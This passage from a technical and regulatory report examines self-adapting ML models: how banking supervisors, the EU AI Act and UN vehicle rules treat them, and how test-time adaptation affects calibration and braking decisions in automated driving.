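It covers statistical and AI models, except for generative and agentic AI, which the agencies exclude because both are new and changing quickly. A credit classifier that adapts during use would therefore normally be covered. KPMG (2026) reports that the agencies plan to ask for public comment on banks' use of AI models, including generative and agentic AI.

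Three of the recommended practices matter most for such a classifier:

- Validation generally takes place before a bank first uses a model. How often the bank repeats it depends partly on how frequently and how extensively the model changes.
- Outcomes analysis compares a model's outputs with what actually happened. If the differences persist beyond the bank's own limits, the bank may need to adjust, recalibrate or redevelop the model.
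- Ongoing monitoring checks whether a model still performs as expected when products, clients or market conditions change.

For default probabilities, outcomes analysis checks calibration by comparing predicted with observed default rates. This requires the bank to link the outcomes to a particular model. A bank with a self-updating classifier would at least have to save every version and record which one scored each loan. Daily updates would require almost constant validation to keep pace, yet the outcomes take a year to arrive. The bank could follow the guidance's suggestions for models used before validation is complete by limiting the classifier's use, monitoring it more closely and telling those who rely on it about its limitations. But the Federal Reserve describes this as a response to special circumstances, such as an urgent business need, and a continually changing model would need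 these measures permanently.

The rules in the euro area are stricter for models that determine how much capital a bank must hold. The Capital Requirements Regulation is binding, and it requires a bank to get permission from the European Central Bank (ECB) to use its own models for credit risk, counterparty risk and market risk. The bank also needs permission to make material changes to an approved credit rating system, and it must notify the ECB of other changes. In its guide, the ECB (2025) explains how it interprets these requirements and intends to apply them. The guide is not law, but a bank that wants permission has good reason to follow it.

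The ECB's revised guide of July 2025 has a new section on machine learning. A&O Shearman's *ECB publishes revised guide to internal models* (2025) summarizes the ECB as wanting such models to be adequately explainable and to perform well enough to justify their complexity. An unsupervised update makes both harder to show. The bank would have to explain why a borrower's default probability changed overnight when neither the borrower's data nor any outcome had changed, and it would have no new default data to show that the change was an improvement.

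A fixed permission process is hard to apply to a model that changes continuously. If each update is small, none may count as a material change, but a year of updates could add up to a different model. A bank could avoid this by leaving the approved model unchanged for calculating capital and letting another model adapt for less critical tasks, such as deciding which accounts staff review first.

### The EU's AI Act

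The AI Act's high-risk category includes AI that assesses people's creditworthiness and many medical devices that contain AI. As adopted in 2024, Article 15 requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and to perform consistently throughout their life. The provider must state the accuracy levels and the metrics used in the instructions for use. The article does not mention calibration, so a provider could include a calibration metric but could also comply by stating how often the predicted class is right. In the screening example, that figure would be 98% for a model that finds no cancers.

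Article 15 also covers high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Their developers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, which the Act calls feedback loops, and must take suitable measures against any loops that remain. For example, if a lending model wrongly rejects applicants from one district, the lender never sees those people repay, so the next round of training data contains nothing to correct the mistake.

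Test-time adaptation creates a shorter loop, in which the model's own predictions change its parameters. This loop does not strictly match the rule's wording, because the predictions do not alter later inputs. But it produces the kind of self-reinforcing error the rule is meant to prevent, so a provider would be unwise to rely on the difference.

Under Article 43, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment, the check that it meets the Act's requirements, after any substantial modification. For systems that continue to learn, changes to the system and its performance do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and documented them at the first assessment. This exception resembles the FDA's change control plans. A provider can easily document an update rule in advance, but without labels or strong assumptions about the shift, it can't determine how well the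 updated system will perform.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, the first major amendment of the AI Act, postponed these duties when it came into force on 27 July 2026. For stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for credit assessment, the start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reports. For AI in products already covered by EU safety legislation, such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Until those dates, the high-risk duties in Articles 15 and 43 do not apply to these systems, although existing laws on banking and medical devices do.

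### Recommendations from researchers

Clinical researchers recommend more specific steps than these laws and guidelines do, but these steps are not mandatory. *Emerging technologies for early risk stratification and precision management*, a review on diabetic kidney disease, proposes setting limits for calibration and performance in advance. When a model crosses a limit, its operators should first update the intercept and slope, and retrain part or all of the model only if that is not enough. This order fits the distinction between level and structural drift. An intercept is a single number, so operators can estimate it from far fewer outcomes than they would need to estimate a whole model.

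Kopanitsa recommends checking calibration regularly and continuously recording missing and late inputs, since these records give a warning before the outcomes are known. *Validation, Calibration and Transparency, More than Accuracy* argues that a diagnostic model that isn't continuously checked against new laboratory results should count as unmonitored, not stable.

All three recommendations come from work on models that stay the same between deliberate updates. If a model keeps adapting, a new intercept would be valid only for the version whose predictions were used to fit it. In Kopanitsa's study, outcomes typically became available after 1 to 3 days for the ward system, 3 to 14 days for sepsis and 2 to 8 weeks for the diagnostic system. An operator who wanted to recalibrate an adapting model would have to pause adaptation for that long, or save the inputs and run each new version on the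 cases with known outcomes.

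## What does automated driving require?

A driving system turns camera images into probabilities and acts on them within a fraction of a second, so nobody can review a doubtful prediction before the car brakes or drives on. The conditions outside can also change faster than a model can adapt.

### From perception to planning

An automated car's perception system finds road users, lanes and obstacles, and its planner chooses the car's path. A detector proposes boxes that may contain an object and scores each one. It discards boxes that score below a threshold, so the planner never receives them.

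As with the clinic's treatment threshold, the right braking threshold depends on how bad each mistake is. If hitting a pedestrian were 19 times as bad as braking unnecessarily, the car should brake whenever the probability of a pedestrian exceeds 5%. Real systems would use a much higher ratio, and so an even lower threshold.

Entropy minimization is risky here because it pushes probabilities below 50% further down, as it does with rare events in medicine. A score of 12% for a faint pedestrian in fog would make the car brake. If adaptation doubles the log-odds, the score drops to 1.8% and the car does not brake.

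Other sensors may not correct the mistake. A simple fusion rule multiplies the odds from each sensor, assuming that the sensors err independently and that a pedestrian was equally likely to be present or absent before any readings. In this example, a pedestrian is standing in the fog, and the radar is right but the camera is wrong.

| Probability of a pedestrian | Before adaptation | After adaptation doubles the camera's log-odds |
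|---|---|---|
| Radar | 90% | 90% |
| Camera | 4% | 0.2% |
| Combined | 27% | 1.5% |

Before adaptation, the camera's odds are 24 to 1 against a pedestrian and the radar's are 9 to 1 in favour. The combined probability is 27%, well above the 5% threshold for braking. After adaptation, the camera's odds are 576 to 1 against, although it has received no new evidence, and the car does not brake. If a third sensor also correctly indicated a pedestrian, with 80% probability, the combined probability would rise only to 6%, just above the threshold.

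Tracking links detections across frames and can compound the error. A tracker that treats five frames as independent combines five scores of 30% into 1.4%. But the same fog covers all five frames, so they are closer to one observation than to five.

Confidence also affects when the car slows down or asks a driver to take over. At 30 metres per second (108 km/h), a driver who needs ten seconds to respond must get the request 300 metres before the point where they have to take over. If high entropy in the perception model's predictions triggers the request, adaptation can delay it by lowering that entropy.

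### Adapting perception and planning together

In *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving*, Fang, Cui and colleagues (2026) adapt models that turn camera images into a planned path. They point out that confident perception can still be wrong and that its errors carry over into the plan. Their method, P²-TTA, therefore adds a second term to the entropy loss, which compares the car's actual position with the position the model predicted a moment earlier. The method keeps an update only if it reduces this difference.

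The test used UniAD, one of six driving models, on recorded drives from the nuScenes data set with severe artificial noise. Path error is the average distance between the planned and recorded positions over the next one to three seconds. All adapted versions in the table include the safeguards against bad updates.

| UniAD | Path error | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images, unadapted | 0.94 m | 0.29% |
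| Noisy images, unadapted | 1.38 m | 0.95% |
| Entropy term only | 1.37 m | 0.83% |
| Motion term only | 1.29 m | 0.99% |
| Both terms | 1.25 m | 0.72% |

The entropy term reduced collisions but hardly changed the path error, while the motion term improved only the path error. With both terms, the model recovered about a third of the performance it had lost to the noise. These results measure only driving performance, so they do not show whether the perception scores became better or worse calibrated.

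The motion term may also be less informative on the road. In the nuScenes test, the planner did not control the car, so the recorded motion gave the model information about what a human driver had done. When the planner steers, the car's motion mostly reflects the planner's own decisions. If the planner steers toward a pedestrian it has not detected, the car follows the plan and the motion term stays small. Fang and colleagues show a simulated drive in which the planner steers and adaptation avoids a sideswipe, but one drive is not enough to establish how informative the motion term is when the planner is in control.

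### How far a car travels while a model adapts

Tent, in its usual ImageNet setting, adapts on batches of 64 images. A camera running at 10 frames a second takes 6.4 seconds to fill such a batch, and a car at 30 metres per second travels 192 metres in that time. Six cameras would fill the batch in about 1.1 seconds, or 32 metres of travel, but the images would show nearly the same scene from six views.

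At this speed, a car crosses a 150-metre fog bank in 5 seconds. That is too short for a single camera to collect a full batch of foggy frames, so every batch mixes fog with clear weather. In the earlier normalization example, the channel had a mean of 2.0 in clear weather and 0.8 in fog. In a half-and-half batch, the mean is 1.4 and the standard deviation is 0.97. A value of 1.2, which is high for a foggy image, is normalized to −0.2. This is better than the −0.8 from clear-weather statistics, but far from the correct +1.0.

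A tunnel changes the light within a frame or two. A car travelling at 30 metres per second passes through a 600-metre tunnel in 20 seconds, or about three batches. The first batch may still contain daylight frames, and when the car leaves the tunnel, the model's parameters are still adapted to it.

Night falls slowly enough for adaptation to keep up. One camera records 18,000 frames in half an hour of dusk, or about 280 batches. But the model is updated on every batch, and repeated entropy minimization tends to raise confidence faster than accuracy.

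A driving system can't wait for a full batch of images before making predictions. Updating on one image at a time doesn't work for networks with batch normalization. Tan and colleagues found that doing so reduced Tent's accuracy on noisy ImageNet images to 0.1%, compared with 2.2% for the unadapted ResNet-50. A sliding window, which combines each new image with the most recent ones, raised Tent's accuracy to 28.1% with 32 images and 29.5% with 64. But a 32-frame window from one camera would still cover 96 metres of driving, so it would lag behind a sudden change.

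Networks with layer normalization avoid the wait because they compute their statistics within each image. P²-TTA adapts such layers after every frame. Each adaptation took between 8 and 47 milliseconds on average, depending on the driving model, and the car would travel at most 1.4 metres in that time. However, Fang and colleagues measured these times on A800 processors, which are built for data centres. A car's computer may be slower and also has to run other tasks.

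### Charging methods for computing time

Most tests pause the data until a method has finished adapting. *Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Under Computational Time Constraints* (Alfarra, Itani and colleagues, 2023) instead sends the data at a constant speed. A method that takes three times as long as the stream allows can adapt on only every third batch, and the most recently adapted model predicts the rest. Tent took 3 times as long as the stream allowed, MEMO took 54 times as long, and DDA, which cleans up each image with a diffusion model, took 810 times as long.

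On ImageNet-C, time limits raised SAR's error from 56.2% to 63.4% and Tent's from 57.3% to 61.6%. The error of SHOT, an older and simpler method, fell from 59.9% to 59.1%, making it the most accurate of the three. Newer methods can therefore outperform older ones because they are given computing time that a car would not have.

This protocol assumes that a second copy of the model can answer while the first adapts, without using extra resources. *Tempora* drops this assumption, so batches that arrive while the system is busy may get no prediction. The table shows its hardest setting, in which a new batch arrives about as fast as an unadapted ResNet-50 can process it.

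| Method | Batches answered | Accuracy on these | Accuracy counting missed batches as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 100% | 18.2% | 18.2% |
| New normalization statistics only | 97.2% | 31.7% | 30.8% |
| Tent | 41.2% | 40.3% | 16.6% |
| ETA | 41.0% | 45.6% | 18.7% |
| SAR | 20.6% | 37.6% | 7.8% |

On the batches it finished in time, Tent was more accurate than updating the statistics alone, but it missed so many batches that leaving the model unadapted would have been better. CMF was the most accurate method on 10 of the 15 corruptions without time limits, but in only 29 of the 240 timed tests. When batches arrived at a quarter of the speed, the ranking was almost the same as without time limits.

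The hardest setting is equivalent to about 1,600 images a second, whereas six cameras at 10 frames a second produce 60. It therefore overstates the load on a car that only had to classify images, although driving models are much larger than a ResNet-50. Tent also makes its predictions before it computes the update, so adapting delayed them by only about 1 millisecond. A car with spare computing capacity could adapt between frames.

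On ImageNet-C, updating only the normalisation statistics is fast, and it also gave a lower ECE than full Tent in experiments by Kim, Sun and colleagues. Neither timing study measures calibration.

Switching adaptation off to save time can be dangerous too. One test in *Tempora* gives each method one second of extra computing time per corruption and then freezes the model. Tent used this up within about 20 batches, before its normalization statistics had settled, and the frozen model's accuracy was 0.1%, which is chance for 1,000 classes. A car that stops adapting should therefore return to a tested model instead of freezing its current one.

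### Adaptation on driving data

The usual driving benchmark trains a model on Cityscapes, which has street scenes in clear weather, and tests it on ACDC, which has fog, night, rain and snow. The model assigns a class to every pixel and is scored by mean intersection over union (mIoU). For each class, mIoU divides the number of pixels that both the prediction and the ground truth assign to the class by the number that either assigns to it, then averages over the classes.

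Tan and colleagues ran through the four conditions ten times without resetting the model.

| Method | Mean IoU over ten rounds | Night, first round | Night, tenth round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 56.7% | 40.3% | 40.3% |
| New normalization statistics only | 52.0% | 38.0% | 38.0% |
| Tent | 52.7% | 40.2% | 30.4% |
| CoTTA | 58.4% | 41.1% | 40.5% |
| EATA-C | 61.6% | 44.3% | 48.7% |

New statistics, which did so well on ImageNet-C, made this model worse. Maharana and colleagues report the same for both new statistics and Tent. They attribute it to the network, a SegFormer, which uses layer normalization, while these methods are designed for batch normalization. That may explain the result for new statistics, but it does not fully explain Tent's. In Tan and colleagues' test, Tent at first performed as well as the unadapted model and then fell behind in nearly every condition, which looks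 more like errors building up over many updates.

In *CD-Buffer*, Song, Kim and Hwang (2026) adapt object detectors by both removing the feature channels most sensitive to the weather and adding small correcting modules. They found that removal works best under severe shifts and addition under moderate ones, so their method balances the two according to how far the features have moved. They claim state-of-the-art performance on Cityscapes, ACDC and KITTI, another set of driving images.

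These studies show that adaptation can help or harm perception in bad weather, but their main results measure accuracy. *DA-Cal* (2026) comes closer to what a planner needs because it evaluates ECE, NLL and the Brier score as well as mIoU on Cityscapes and ACDC. It also compares its calibrator with source-fitted temperature scaling and PseudoCal. However, its models adapt to the new conditions before deployment, using unlabelled images collected beforehand, so the comparison does not cover a model that keeps adapting on the road.

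### Calibration of pixels and boxes

An ECE computed over all pixels can hide the errors that matter most. A Cityscapes image has about 2.1 million pixels, most of them road, buildings, plants or sky. A distant pedestrian might cover 1,000. If the model labels all 1,000 "road" with 99% confidence, the image's ECE rises by less than 0.05 percentage points.

Neighbouring pixels also tend to be right or wrong together. A million pixels from one foggy street provide far fewer than a million independent checks, so the number of labelled scenes limits how precisely anyone can measure calibration. Errors also cluster at the edges of objects, where a single temperature for the whole image may be too low even if it suits the road surface.

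What counts as correct is less clear for boxes, which need both the right class and enough overlap with the real object. Of 100 boxes with 80% confidence, 80 might overlap the object by at least 50%, but only 60 by at least 70%. The detector is then calibrated at the 50% threshold but overconfident by 20 points at the 70% threshold.

ECE covers only the boxes a detector outputs, so it doesn't count missed objects. If sharpening pushes a faint pedestrian's score below the threshold, that box drops out of the calculation, and ECE over the remaining boxes may improve. A test for driving would have to report missed objects together with calibration, with separate results for pedestrians and for different distances and weather conditions.

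### Safety standards

Three standards deal with this kind of failure, and all are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise even though nothing has broken, for example when a working camera can't make out a pedestrian in fog. UL 4600 centres on a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an automated vehicle is acceptably safe.

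ISO/PAS 8800 is specifically about AI in road vehicles. According to BSI's *Road vehicles safety and artificial intelligence*, it covers unsafe behaviour due to insufficient outputs, systematic errors and random hardware errors in AI elements. An overconfident camera model would fall under insufficient outputs. In April 2026, a UN working group on AI in vehicles included all three standards in its reading list. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, gives the list with the editions ISO 21448:2022 and ISO/PAS 8800:2024.

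Such standards largely let the manufacturer choose the metrics and limits. A manufacturer could include evidence in its safety case that pedestrian detection is calibrated in fog, but that evidence would apply only to the model it tested.

### The UN rules on automated driving

In June 2026, a UN vehicle forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The forum adopted matching rules under two international agreements, as a Global Technical Regulation and as draft UN Regulation No. 185.

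Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified the member countries of the draft on 30 July 2026. Unless more than a fifth of them object, it will take effect six months later, at the end of January 2027.

*ADS* (2026), the UN Economic Commission for Europe's proposed global regulation, requires a safety management system, a safety case, and tests in simulation, on a track and on real roads. Manufacturers must also monitor their vehicles after release and report on them. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a draft that requires manufacturers to define the conditions in which the system may operate, including weather and lighting.

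Adaptation complicates that last requirement. If the manufacturer excludes dense fog, the car must detect it. Test-time updates lower the adapted model's entropy, but high entropy in a frozen copy of the perception model could still serve as a warning. The updates also wouldn't affect a separate visibility sensor.

Uncertainty is at least on the experts' agenda. The UN working group's document list on GlobalAutoRegs shows that China submitted papers in March 2026 on evaluating the uncertainty of object detectors and on managing uncertainty from prediction to planning. Intermediate drafts of amendments to the new regulations are due by January 2028 and final drafts by January 2029, according to the same site.

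### Software that changes after approval

The UN's approach to software updates assumes that a manufacturer prepares a new version and then determines whether it needs approval. UN Regulation No. 156 covers the management of these updates. UNECE's non-binding guidance, *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* (2024), recommends that AI updates not significantly modify certified functions without renewed certification, and that manufacturers validate AI systems before deployment.

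Some organizations involved in automated driving have rejected or restricted learning on the road. FIA (2021), the international federation of motoring organizations, said vehicles should not have self-learning functions in operation. In a discussion of online learning recorded in UNECE's *Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the carmakers' association OICA agreed that a new version of AI software needs approval if it affects a vehicle's type approval.

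Neither position settles how to assess a model that updates itself within approved limits. The ECB's permission process for bank models has the same difficulty with small updates that add up to a different model. In *Artificial Intelligence in road vehicles* (2024), the UK Department for Transport identified a broader gap. Several UN regulations require a functional safety assessment, but there was no UN framework for assessing AI in a safety-critical system.

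A car that updates its model every 6.4 seconds produces about 560 versions an hour, and a thousand such cars soon have a thousand different models. As with the hospital scans, testing every version in advance would not be feasible, but the car could save them all. P²-TTA changes about 30,000 parameters in UniAD, which take up 0.12 megabytes, so saving every version would need less than 70 megabytes an hour.

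The design that gives each hospital scanner its own pre-tested normalization settings would also be more practical for cars, with one set each for clear weather, fog and night. The car could switch sets within one frame, without waiting to fill a batch, and each set could have its own calibration temperature. The manufacturer would need labelled scenes for every condition and a reliable way to choose the right set at the edge of a fog bank.
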